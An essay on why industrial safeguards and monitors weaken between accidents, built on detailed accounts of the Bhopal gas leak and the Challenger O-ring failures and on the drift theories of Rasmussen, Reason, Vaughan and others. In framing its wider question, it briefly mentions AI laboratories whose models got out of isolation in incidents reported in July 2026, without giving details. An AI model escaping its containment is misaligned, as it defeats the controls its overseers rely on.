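# Why Containment Weakens Between Accidents, and Whether Safety Monitors Survive One

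## What containment and monitoring are, and how they weakened at Bhopal

Containment means keeping something dangerous inside a set boundary, such as a toxic gas in its tank, radioactive material in a reactor, or an AI system in its test environment. Monitoring means watching for signs that something is going wrong. Organisations that handle such hazards tend to tighten both after an accident, but safety researchers have long worried that they let both slip again in later years. The pesticide plant at Bhopal, in central India, is a good example of such slipping. By the night of 2 to 3 December 1984, most of the protections around its most dangerous tank had weakened, and investigators could date much of that decline.

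The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, in which the American company Union Carbide Corporation held 50.9 per cent. It made an insecticide, Sevin, using methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and gives off a great deal of heat when it mixes with water. Late on 2 December, between 450 and 900 kg of water got into Tank 610, which held about 41 tonnes of MIC. The tank heated up, the pressure rose, and soon after midnight a safety valve opened. Gas poured out over the city for about two hours while most people slept. The official death toll is 3,787. The French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014), an accident file for engineers and regulators, gives other estimates of between 5,000 and 25,000. *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy* (2024), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), puts the deaths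 in the first 48 hours alone at about 5,000.

### The safeguards around Tank 610

A safeguard is any device, procedure or rule meant to prevent an accident or limit its harm. Most of the dates for Bhopal's safeguards come from the March 1985 report of the team that Union Carbide sent to the plant after the leak. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary for chemical engineers, arranges the team's findings as a timetable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*, Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, presented the findings while arguing that any blame for lax supervision lay with the plant's Indian staff, so the company had an interest in a long list of local failings. But later accounts by people with no stake in that argument agree with most of the list.

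The first safeguard in the timetable is refrigeration, which kept the stored MIC at around 0°C because MIC can react with itself and give off heat. Ayres and Rohatgi (1987), in *Bhopal*, put that reaction at up to 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C. Union Carbide's operating manual set a ceiling of 15°C, and the company's sister plant at Institute, West Virginia, never let its MIC go above 5°C. In June 1984 the Bhopal plant shut its refrigeration down, "apparently to save electricity" according to Ayres and Rohatgi, and the MIC sat at roughly 15 to 20°C from then until December. The French Ministry traces the plan to January 1982 and adds that American auditors, who visited that May and found a great deal wrong, did not oppose it. National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) also describes a deliberate change, but says the plant had moved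 the refrigeration to another area.

The same decision also led the staff to disconnect the tank's temperature alarm. The alarm was set for a cold tank, so it rang all the time once the tank was warm. The staff did not reset it for a higher temperature.

The tank's vents led to the vent gas scrubber, an 18-metre tower in which circulating caustic soda neutralised the gas. Operators put its pump on standby on 23 October, the day they shut down the MIC production unit. After that, somebody had to start the scrubber by hand, and staff were no longer checking the soda regularly. Ayres and Rohatgi describe the scrubber as down for maintenance rather than on standby. A supervisor started the pumps on the night of the release. The flow meter showed no flow, although the later investigation suggested that some soda had circulated. Even a working scrubber might not have achieved much. Both Ayres and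 Rohatgi and the French Ministry consider it far too small for a release of this size.

The flare tower, which came after the scrubber, was meant to burn off any gas that reached it. It was out of service because a crew had removed a corroded length of its pipe and nobody had yet replaced it. The French Ministry dates this to a few days before the leak and notes that the plant made no substitute arrangement; the Loss Prevention Bulletin doesn't say when the work began. A supervisor telephoned the assistant plant manager at home at about 1 a.m., and the manager ordered the flare turned on, then learned that it was unavailable. Ayres and Rohatgi think it was fortunate that the flare could not be used, since so large a flow of gas would have caused a violent explosion there.

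The last barrier was a curtain of water sprays, which could knock down small amounts of MIC up to a height of 12 to 15 metres, but the gas was escaping from a vent 33 metres up. Single jets could reach 35 metres, but only if the crew ran them one at a time. The French Ministry gives different heights, 10 metres for the sprays and 40 for the vent, which also put the gas out of the curtain's reach.

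The plant was also supposed to keep a spare tank, Tank 619, empty so that operators could drain a troubled tank into it. Tank 619 was usable, with less than one tonne in a space for 60, but nobody opened the connecting valve because the level gauge wrongly showed the tank about a fifth full.

That gauge was a monitor, which is an instrument, program, person or body that is supposed to detect and report problems. The plant's other monitors did little better. The pressure in Tank 610 read 1.1 bar at 10.20 p.m. and 1.7 bar at 11 p.m., after a change of shift. The new operator took the reading as normal because the working range ran up to 2.7 bar, and he may not have known the earlier figure. Ayres and Rohatgi give a less forgiving account, in which he and his supervisor assumed that the instruments were faulty. In either case, the rapid rise in pressure was the warning, and the plant had no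 alarm for it. The operator sounded the toxic gas siren at 12.50 a.m. Five minutes later, staff switched off the external siren, as the plant's procedures required, and it did not sound at full strength again until 2.30, when the leak was ending.

### How the tank lost its isolation

Isolation is the part of containment that cuts physical or network connections between the hazard and the outside. For a tank of MIC, it mainly meant keeping water and dirt out. The plant could do this with closed valves, metal plates called slip blinds that workers slid into a pipe before washing it, and a slight overpressure of nitrogen to keep anything from drifting in.

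Bloch and Vaughen (2024), in *The Bhopal Gas Tragedy*, trace how containment weakened through a series of actions, hardly any of which looked reckless. Union Carbide's design standard called for stainless steel, since rust makes MIC set into a solid that clogs pipes. To save money, the engineers at Bhopal built the tank's vent lines in carbon steel, which rusts. That was tolerable as long as nitrogen flowed steadily through the lines and kept moist air out. Soon after the unit started up, however, operators stopped using the transfer pumps (Bloch and Vaughen presume that the pumps were unreliable) and began to push MIC out of the tank with nitrogen pressure. To build up that pressure they had to close the vent valve, which stopped the flow of nitrogen that had kept the lines dry. The lines rusted and the solid built up in them. Workers therefore began washing the pipes with water, even though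 water had to be kept out of the tank.

The solid also stopped valves from closing tightly. The Indian government's scientific inquiry, *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas* (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985), which Bloch and Vaughen quote, found that the operating staff had come to accept both the choked lines and the washing as routine. It also found that Tank 610 had no positive nitrogen pressure from 22 October to 2 December. Forty years after the event, parts of the reconstruction are still inference, but the six weeks without nitrogen pressure are not. On 30 November and 1 December, operators tried and failed to pressurise the tank, which fits a valve that would not seal.

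### Decay, relaxation and coverage gaps

The Loss Prevention Bulletin attributes the scale of the disaster to "the incremental degradation of previously well designed safety measures". This is a fair summary, but it combines several things that are worth distinguishing.

A safeguard decays when its real strength falls below what its purpose requires, whether or not the written rule has changed. The rule requiring slip blinds, for example, remained in force, but American auditors noted in 1982 that workers were cleaning filters without blinding the lines. On 2 December 1984 the night shift's maintenance sheet listed washing the pipe but did not mention a blind, so the worker washed it without one. The flare had decayed too. It was out of service waiting for a piece of pipe, although nobody had decided that the plant could do without a flare.

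Relaxation is a deliberate, recorded decision to weaken or remove a safeguard, such as the decision to switch off the refrigeration at Bhopal. Relaxation does not always cause decay. Switching off the cooling would have saved money without harm if the plant had emptied its tanks first. But the tanks were still in use, and when production stopped in October, the plant left tens of tonnes of MIC in storage, apparently on the assumption that an idle unit was safe. The safeguard then fell well short of its purpose, so this relaxation also caused decay.

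A coverage gap is an activity to which nobody ever applied an existing safeguard. Bhopal had a small one, which repairs would not have closed because nothing had broken. While the scrubber was running, a low flow of soda would automatically start a second pump. But nobody had ever connected the storage tank's pressure controller to the pumps, so if the tank began venting while the scrubber was on standby, the pumps would not start until someone noticed.

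The water curtain was built for small leaks near the ground and, as far as the record shows, was as strong in 1984 as when it was installed, so it belongs under none of these headings. The scrubber's size was also a limit of the original design. Counting such limits as decay would overstate how safe the plant had once been.

The quiet period is the time between serious accidents in an organisation or industry. Bhopal fits this definition awkwardly, because the industry had no known history of runaway reactions in stored MIC, but people were being hurt at the plant while its safeguards weakened. Ayres and Rohatgi know of no earlier case in which commercial-grade MIC had begun reacting with itself, though Union Carbide had been making it since about 1967. At the plant, the French Ministry lists a phosgene leak that killed a worker in December 1981, an MIC leak that poisoned some 20 employees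 in January 1982, and another death from toxic gas in January 1984. It also traces the plan to stop the refrigeration to January 1982. The plant was losing about $4 million a year, and a savings programme in 1983 brought layoffs, less maintenance and fewer inspections.

### What it means for a monitor to survive

A monitor can survive an accident in three senses: it can keep measuring during the accident, its record can outlast the accident, or the monitoring can continue afterwards. At Bhopal, Tank 610's pressure gauge reached the top of its scale, 4.8 bar, near the start of the release, and later calculation put the average pressure during the release at 13.4 bar. Nobody wrote down the tank's temperature that evening, and investigators had to work out from the residue that it had passed 200°C. Health workers who followed the exposed population afterwards gradually lost track of most of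 them, as the bodies in charge changed and people moved away.

These can easily occur separately. For example, a gauge can fail within minutes but leave a useful record up to that point. An organisation can also install excellent monitors after a disaster and stop reading them ten years later.

### The dispute over sabotage

Union Carbide has a different explanation of how the water got in. In March 1985 Anderson avoided the word sabotage but suggested that it "could have been a deliberate action". Kalelkar (1988) set out the theory that a disgruntled employee had connected a water hose directly to the tank. That conference paper, *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, came out of the company's work with the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. In a later statement, Union Carbide maintains that only sabotage could have caused the leak.

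The rival theory is that water from the pipe washing ran back through leaking or open valves. A later article in the Loss Prevention Bulletin lists the objections that the water pressure was too low, that closed valves stood in the way, and that investigators who drilled into the connecting pipe two months afterwards found it dry. It also gives the replies that nobody knows which valves the workers had opened to help the washing, and that such a hot runaway reaction could have blown the pipe dry. The question may never have a firm answer, because the Indian government kept outside investigators away from the site and key witnesses, and the few interviews took place more than a year after the event.

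The safeguards were in poor condition whether or not someone let the water in deliberately. The refrigeration had been switched off in June, months before the alleged sabotage on 2 December. At the press conference where Anderson raised the possibility of a deliberate act, the company conceded that the refrigeration, the temperature alarm and the flare had all been out of action. The French Ministry finds that all the reports agree on the plant's degraded condition.

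It is much less certain that sound safeguards would have held the gas, given the size of the scrubber and the flare. The case is strongest for refrigeration. Union Carbide concluded in its own report that a colder tank would have slowed the reaction and "considerably extended the time available for corrective action" (quoted on the campaign page *The Crime of Union Carbide*).

### Four views of why safeguards weaken

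People disagree about why safeguards weaken and whether they must. Some blame cost and workload. Others think that years without an accident lead people to overestimate how safe they are. Still others argue that relaxing a safeguard is often justified, or that organisations can prevent decay if they work at it. Three questions help to decide between these views: do safeguards measurably weaken in the years after an accident, do monitors keep working during an accident, and do they stay in force afterwards? Evidence on these questions comes from several industries and, more recently, from the AI laboratories whose models got out of isolation in incidents that came to light in July 2026.

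## The view that cost and workload wear safeguards down

Safeguards take money and effort every day, and the accidents they prevent almost never happen. According to the first view, that is enough to explain why safeguards weaken, even if nobody decides that safety matters less. People short of money or time save a little where they can, and cutting back on a safeguard usually does no visible harm for a long time.

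The best-known version comes from Jens Rasmussen, an engineer who studied industrial risk for several decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he discussed Bhopal, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works, the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge and the Chernobyl reactor disaster. He argued that each organisation had been moving toward an accident for some time, under pressure to be cost-effective, and that none of the accidents came from a coincidence of independent failures and human errors.

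### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen observes that written instructions leave much open, such as when and how to act, and that people practically never follow them to the letter. Civil servants who want to disrupt an office without walking out can do so by obeying every rule. People can therefore do the same work in many ways, and Rasmussen draws three boundaries around these. Beyond the first, the organisation fails economically. Beyond the second, the workload is more than the staff will accept. Beyond the third, the work is no longer safe, and an accident may follow if nobody can undo the crossing.

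Conditions change from day to day, so people working inside these boundaries keep trying new ways of doing things. Rasmussen compares the result to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. Random changes alone would not move the work in any particular direction, but two steady pressures do. Managers push for cheaper methods to avoid economic failure, and staff look for easier ones to avoid overload. Both groups can tell when they are near the boundary they are avoiding, but hardly anyone can tell when they are near the third, the limit of what is safe. Changes that save money or effort therefore tend to stick, and on average the work moves toward that limit.

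Rasmussen argues that the erosion of safeguards goes unnoticed because hazardous plants have several layers of defence, so a breach in one has no immediate effect. Whether a shortcut is safe also depends on what other people have done elsewhere. His diagram of the Zeebrugge accident, in which the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized, includes separate decisions about the ship's stability, the design of the berths, excess passengers, overloaded lorries, the transfer of the ship to the Zeebrugge route and the crew's working patterns. The people who made these decisions were trying to save time or money in their own area of work, and none of them could see the whole system.

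Rasmussen concludes that where cost pressure dominates, layered defences are likely to "degenerate systematically through time". Eventually a quite normal variation in someone's behaviour triggers an accident. He thinks that if that person had acted differently, something else would very likely have triggered it later.

In the model, safety campaigns push work away from the boundary, but only while they continue, because the pressures of cost and workload never stop. If a disaster sets off a burst of inspections and spending, those pressures move the work back toward the boundary once the burst fades. Extra margin may not solve the problem either. Rasmussen cites studies of anti-lock brakes and separate cycle paths in which road users adapted to the improvement and so offset some of its benefit.

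The model gives a direction but no speed, so it can't be used to predict whether a plant will reach the boundary in two years or twenty. In *Going Solid*, an article on patient safety, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) call the model "descriptive rather than normative" and picture current practice as a point that constantly moves and can also jump. The title refers to the moment when an organisation uses up the last of its slack, after which trouble in one part spreads quickly to the others.

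### What Reason, Snook and Dekker add

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, described the same conflict as one between production and protection. Work Safety Hub's *Beyond ordinary part 2 organisational accidents*, a blog post that draws on Reason's 1997 book, points out that the safety margin shrinks if production rises while protection stays the same. For example, an inspector who could keep up with ten tanks may not be able to keep up with twenty.

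The people in Rasmussen's model mostly cannot see the danger, whereas Reason (1998), in *Achieving a safe culture*, is more interested in dangers that managers know about and leave alone. He argues that every complex system has gaps in its defences, and that organisations differ in what they do about the ones they find. One of his examples is Barings, a British bank ruined by a trader in its Singapore office. Just before the collapse, managers in London noticed that they could not account for tens of millions of pounds in that office's dealings. The group treasurer later admitted that balancing the books should have come first, "but there was always something else more pressing". Reason also thinks that people stop being afraid when nothing goes wrong, an idea that belongs to the second view.

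Scott Snook, an organisational theorist and former military engineer, studied a case in which saving money played little part. In 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a course page on safety theory, the causes included an error by the helicopter crews, a partial failure of the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft, and poor coordination between American forces in the area. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook used the term practical drift for the way people's actions slowly depart from written procedures. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* distinguishes Snook's mechanism from Rasmussen's: in Snook's account, each local unit adapts the rules to its own circumstances and so departs from the central design. These adaptations can make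 sense within a unit but be dangerous when that unit has to work with another that has adapted differently.

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, went furthest in explaining accidents without blaming a person or a broken part. In *Drift into Failure* (2011), subtitled "From Hunting Broken Components to Understanding Complex Systems", he argues that people move toward an accident in small steps while doing their ordinary jobs. An investigator who looks for the part that broke, or the person who misbehaved, may therefore find nothing that explains the disaster.

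These additions make the view richer but harder to test. On Rasmussen's and Reason's accounts, safeguards should last longer when an organisation relieves the pressure on its budgets and staff. Snook's account doesn't imply this, because even a well-funded unit with time to spare would adapt the rules to suit itself.

### Why prevention earns no credit

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain why a shortcut, which goes unpunished in Rasmussen's model, is often rewarded as well. Over a decade they did more than a dozen case studies of firms, from car makers to chemical companies, to find out why programmes to improve quality and maintenance so often failed. Safety was not their main subject, but the mechanism applies to safety too.

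Output depends on how many hours people work and on how much each hour yields, which Repenning and Sterman call capability. Maintenance, training and improvement build capability, while wear and obsolescence reduce it. Managers who need more output can ask for harder work, which helps at once, or invest in capability, which helps later, if at all. When staff have no more hours to give, they skip maintenance to free up time. Output rises at first, in a "grace period", because the extra hours go into production and the machines are still in good order. Then capability falls, and output with it, so managers press harder and staff skip more maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call this loop the capability trap.

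Suppose a crew spends 36 hours a week on production and 4 on maintenance, and makes 10 units per production hour, or 360 a week. It then drops the maintenance to spend all 40 hours on production, and output rises to 400. If capability then falls by 1 per cent a week, weekly output stays above the old level until the twelfth week, and total output stays ahead until the twenty-third. A manager who looks at the total after three months will mistakenly conclude that the change worked.

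Managers also misread the effects of pressure. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager demands the equivalent of six more productive hours per person per week. Staff find two by cutting breaks and four by cutting training and improvement. The manager sees only the total, overestimates the effect of pressure by a factor of three, and concludes that the staff had been slacking. Staff have reasons to hide the shortcuts, so the mistake goes uncorrected. Meanwhile, the firm promotes people who rescue late projects and broken production lines, while those who prevented a breakdown have no visible result to show. The article takes its title, "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened," from an engineer at a car company who was describing this pattern.

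Repenning and Sterman describe two cases in which this decline was reversed. One is the chemical company Du Pont, which found in 1991 that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, while its plants ran 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. It had cut planned maintenance and was paying for breakdowns instead. Plants that joined a programme to reverse this cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20 per cent, while costs at 23 comparable plants outside it rose by 7 per cent. Nobody assigned the plants at random, so the ones that joined may already have been better run. One member of the team said that as soon as the problems declined, the company would take people off the work and the problems would return. Company-wide cost-cutting then led to large job losses, which weakened the programme.

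The other case, BP's refinery at Lima, Ohio, complicates the idea that safeguards weaken for lack of money. One team there stopped a wasteful flaring of butane in two weeks, for $5,000, and saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and how to fix it for eight years, but had not acted because they believed they had no time for improvements. The refinery's monitors had also been unreliable. Its online analysers, which measure the product as it flows, worked 75 per cent of the time, and staff did not trust them. After the programme, they worked 97 per cent of the time and staff trusted them.

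Lyneis and Madnick (2009), in *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety*, built a similar feedback model for safety rules. They conclude that production pressure can stop an organisation learning from its mistakes however openly its people communicate, and that commitment to safety has to include time for safety tasks. They also warn against relying on stricter enforcement after an incident, which doesn't address why people broke the rules. A simulation of this kind shows that the assumed links are enough to produce erosion in the model, but not that they cause it in real plants.

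### How standby equipment decays unseen

A factory in the capability trap gets some warning because its machines start to break down, and it has a financial reason to escape. Standby equipment, such as a flare, a relief valve or a backup pump, provides neither the warning nor the financial reason. It sits idle most of the time, so a fault has no immediate effect and stays hidden until an emergency or a proof test, which is a periodic check that the device still works.

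Suppose a device fails at a constant rate of λ times a year, and that every proof test finds any fault, which the crew repairs at once. The chance that the device has failed is then close to zero just after a test and grows by about λ a year. (The exact value after t years is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small.) If T is the number of years between tests, the chance reaches about λT just before the next one. The average over the interval is half of that:

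average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

If a device has 0.02 failures a year and is tested yearly, the average probability that it will not work when needed is 0.01. With a test every four years, it is 0.04. If an accident requires three independent layers to fail together, their probabilities multiply, so a fourfold increase in each makes it 64 times more likely that all three fail.

| | Test every year | Test every four years |
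|---|---|---|
| Chance that one layer fails when needed | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Chance that all three layers fail | 1 in a million | 64 in a million |
| Faults that tests find in each layer per year | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |

The multiplication treats the layers as independent. A shared power supply, for example, would make the combined figures worse. Testing all three layers on the same day would double both combined figures, because the layers would be at their weakest together, but it would leave the ratio at 64.

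The plant in this example still has its three layers and nobody has repealed a rule, so an inspector who counted the layers would find none missing. If the tests fell behind schedule, the safeguards decayed without anyone relaxing them. If a manager approved the longer interval, that did relax them, but it may have looked like a minor change to a maintenance schedule.

The last row of the table may be the most troubling, because crews find about the same number of faults a year under either schedule. The faults arise at the same rate but go undiscovered for longer. The maintenance log therefore looks no worse, and the plant runs only a quarter as many tests. If the three layers are needed once every ten years, they will all fail together about once in 10 million years with yearly tests, and about once in 156,000 years with a test every four years. No plant will run long enough for anyone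 to observe the difference.

Rasmussen's studies in the early 1960s showed that engineers could build extremely reliable safety systems from ordinary components, provided that operators kept to certain conditions on repair. In his 1997 paper he added that the safety case for a nuclear plant is based on the assumption that staff will check how often each defence fails while the plant is running. If a plant cuts its tests, it loses some of its protection and also the evidence that would have shown the loss.

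### Whether drift is visible only in hindsight

Critics object that investigators see drift because they already know an accident happened, which makes it easy to find departures from procedure and present them as a gradual decline. Dekker himself makes part of this objection in an earlier book, which *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes. He suggests that as many departures from procedure may precede safe outcomes as precede accidents. Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, holds that variation in how people work usually produces "a drift to success", because they learn to handle situations that the rules don't cover.

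People who hold the view accept much of this. Rasmussen points out that after any accident it is easy to find someone who broke a formal rule by following normal practice, and he considers written instructions an unreliable standard for judging behaviour. *Rasmussen and practical drift* gives the usual reply that rule-breaking is only one part of drift, which also includes changes in people's priorities and in how they perceive risk.

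That reply is weak on its own, since priorities and perceptions are even easier to read into the past than broken rules. A better reply is that anybody can check the condition of a safeguard before an accident, such as whether a valve closes or a test is overdue. At Bhopal, the American auditors had noted the missing slip blinds more than two years before the disaster, so the weakness was visible at the time. It is less clear that the weakness predicted the disaster, since nobody has counted the plants that had equally poor audits and no disaster.

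Measuring how close a whole organisation is to the boundary is much harder than checking a valve. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, a proposal for observing drift in software systems, identifies two obstacles. First, many useful signals are shares of a total, such as how a team divides its effort, and standard anomaly detection can confuse a harmless trade-off with a build-up of risk. If testing falls from 4 per cent of a team's time to 2, testing has halved, yet the change looks smaller than a harmless ten-point shift between two kinds of programming. Second, software changes so fast that a model of normal behaviour goes out of date before the rare event occurs.

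This leaves the view with a weakness. If nobody can locate the boundary of safe performance in advance, people can end up judging that an organisation crossed it whenever there was an accident and stayed inside it whenever there wasn't, which is circular. Rasmussen's diagram, as it stands, has this problem. The proof-test calculation avoids it because all its inputs can be measured beforehand.

### What would count against the view

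Reason describes a case that is hard to explain on this view. From the early 1860s to the late 1880s, British warships had more sailors than work, because steam had replaced the sails that crews used to tend. Officers kept the men busy with polishing. A captain's promotion depended largely on how brightly his ship shone, and some captains spent large sums of their own money on paint and polish. Crews took the watertight doors off their hinges and filed and rubbed them until they gleamed and were no longer watertight. The safeguard decayed because the crews had too little to do and the captains were willing to spend extra money. A defender of the view could reply that the officers were still following an incentive, but that reduces the view to the claim that safeguards suffer when an organisation rewards something else, which few people would dispute.

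Organisations that keep their safeguards at full strength through decades of heavy pressure would also count against this view, at least in its strong form, which holds that defences degenerate systematically. Some such organisations may exist. The report of an October 1989 World Bank workshop on safety and risk management stated that certain "high reliability organizations" had learned to work efficiently and safely close to the boundary, but that the management of many other industrial operations had not kept pace with their technology. Rasmussen was an editor of the workshop's findings, so he presumably did not think that pressure always wears safeguards down.

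The most useful test of this view is when safeguards weaken. If cost and workload are the cause, safeguards should weaken when budgets tighten or output targets rise, whether the last accident was one year ago or twenty. If safeguards weaken steadily as an accident recedes into the past, in rich organisations as much as in poor ones, something else is the cause. Bhopal is only one plant, but it favours the cost explanation, because its safeguards weakened while it was losing money and despite recent accidents among its workers.

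## The view that uneventful years teach the wrong lesson

The second view is that people who run something dangerous for years without an accident come to believe the danger is smaller than they first thought and lower their precautions to match, even when they have enough money and time. In the 1970s, the British sociologist Barry Turner described how disasters build up slowly. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan later studied the best-known case, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. NASA kept records thorough enough to trace one safeguard, a pair of rubber seals, from flight to flight.

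### Turner's incubation period

Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared the public inquiries into three major disasters to find common causes. The institutions had held rigid beliefs about their hazards, ignored outsiders' complaints and tended to play down danger as it emerged. Some had also let a conspicuous but less serious problem distract them.

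The 2023 article *Barry Turner* describes Turner's sequence, in which an organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions that suit them. Events that contradict those beliefs then accumulate unnoticed during an incubation period. At Bhopal, for example, operators knew that solids were choking the vent lines but treated this as a cleaning problem. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) adds that organisations filter out or fail to recognise warnings during this period, so the problems keep growing.

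Turner thought that an inquiry's recommendations turn a confused problem into a well-defined one, which the organisation can then absorb. Leadership Reverie (2022), a blog that summarises Turner, warns against judging the people who faced the problem beforehand as if they had seen it in that form. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) studies an Aloha Airlines jet whose fuselage failed in 1988 and argues that some failures involve no error that anyone could have foreseen. The failure of the shuttle's seals was not such a case, because NASA engineers had objected to the design more than eight years before the accident.

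### The seals, flight by flight

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments. At each joint between segments, called a field joint, two rubber O-rings kept the hot gas in. The second ring was a backup for the first. Putty in front of the rings protected them from the heat, and the designers did not expect hot gas to touch them.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), often called the Rogers Commission after its chairman, reported that the contractor, Morton Thiokol, found in a 1977 pressure test that the joint bent open, although its analysis had predicted that the joint would close. Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant trouble. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos, which his branch chief signed,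 and the Commission found no reply to either.

In 1980 NASA classified the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that its total failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup, a second sealing ring. Yet according to NASA's own entry for the joint, nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of its maximum.

The second flight, in November 1981, came back with one ring eroded to a depth of 53 thousandths of an inch. NASA never found deeper erosion in a field joint on any booster it recovered. Nobody mentioned this erosion at the top-level review before the third flight, or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

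After further tests, Marshall's managers concluded that they could not rely on the second ring, and in December 1982 they removed the R from the joint's criticality rating. The joint now broke a rule that required a backup, so NASA waived the rule in March 1983, less than a week before the sixth flight. The waiver relaxed the safety requirement, although several of the managers involved told the Commission that they had still expected the second ring to work in all but the worst cases.

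Damage became common from the tenth flight, in February 1984, partly because of a safety check. Before each launch, crews pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. The putty could hide a faulty ring by holding the pressure itself, so NASA raised the test pressure to blow through it. But this left holes in the putty that directed jets of hot gas onto the ring at ignition. Only one of the first nine flights, with test pressures of 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, had shown a problem in a field joint. After the pressure rose to 200, more than half did. In the joint at the booster's nozzle, the share of flights with damage went from 12 to 56 to 88 per cent as the pressure rose in two steps. Thiokol and NASA knew that the test could cause erosion, but accepted this to be sure the ring could seal.

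They also produced a limit for tolerable erosion. Thiokol calculated that a jet could remove at most 90 thousandths of an inch, and a laboratory ring had held with 95 thousandths missing, a margin of about 5 per cent. On that basis Marshall recorded that no remedy was necessary, and the eleventh flight went ahead "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".

The fifteenth flight, in January 1985, took off with the rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. Soot got past the first ring in two field joints, and heat reached a second ring for the first time. Thiokol told Marshall that the cold had made this more likely, and called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable". Its analysis was 18 pages long when Marshall's managers reviewed it, but only one page reached the top-level review, and that page did not mention temperature.

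Three months later, on the seventeenth flight, the first ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 171 thousandths of an inch, against a supposed maximum of 90, and never sealed. The second ring also eroded but held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which formally required that the problem be dealt with before flight. He then waived it for each of the next six flights, reasoning that the pressure used in that joint's leak test had been too low and that raising it would solve the problem.

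In December 1985 Thiokol asked to close the seal problem in the tracking system, although its engineers were still working on a solution. When the Commission asked Brian Russell of Thiokol why he had proposed this, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, somebody marked the problem as closed. Mulloy later said this was an error, but the tracking system, which should have flagged the seals at the final review, no longer listed them as an open problem.

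### How the burden of proof reversed

On 27 January the forecast for the launch site was well below freezing. Thiokol's engineers were worried because cold rubber springs back slowly, and a ring had to follow the opening joint within a fraction of a second. In bench tests at 100°F (38°C), a ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

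That evening they recommended by telephone that NASA not launch with the rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier launch. The Commission took evidence from people on both ends of the call. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the existing case for flying. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. During the break, Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching.

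A readiness review normally required a contractor to show that its equipment was fit to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that this time they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Lund said much the same, and added that it took him several days to realise that the roles had switched. The engineers could not meet that standard because they had only one very cold flight with bad damage, and somebody on the call pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on the twenty-second flight, at 75°F.

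The flight records supported a stronger case for delay than anyone made that night. The managers looked only at flights with damage, which were scattered between 53 and 75°F with no obvious pattern. The undamaged flights had nearly all been warm. By the Commission's count, all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, against three of the twenty at 66°F or above. This pattern holds only for the field joints, since the nozzle joints were damaged on many warm days too. Leaving out one of the twenty, the fourth flight, whose boosters sank, there were 23 flights, seven of them with damage. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest would all be among those seven would be about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence because the cut-off was chosen after seeing the data, but the pattern was strong enough to justify waiting for a warmer day.

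Challenger took off the next morning with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C). It broke apart after 73 seconds, and all seven people aboard died.

### Mistake or calculation

Vaughan coined the term normalization of deviance for what had happened to the seals over those years. People come to accept a departure from the safety standard because nothing bad follows, and the accepted departure becomes the starting point for judging the next one. She had expected to find what the "amoral calculator" account describes, in which managers weigh the likely penalty for breaking a rule against the benefit, and break it if the benefit is greater. Vaughan sets out this account in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* in order to dispute it. Applied to Challenger, it would mean that managers knew the risk and accepted it to keep to the schedule.

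In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes how she abandoned that account. She had chosen Challenger as a case of misconduct and picked three of the most controversial alleged rule violations to examine in depth. In the thirteenth month she discovered that the actions she had taken for violations followed NASA's rules. She started again, with more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and concluded that the accident came from "mistake, not misconduct".

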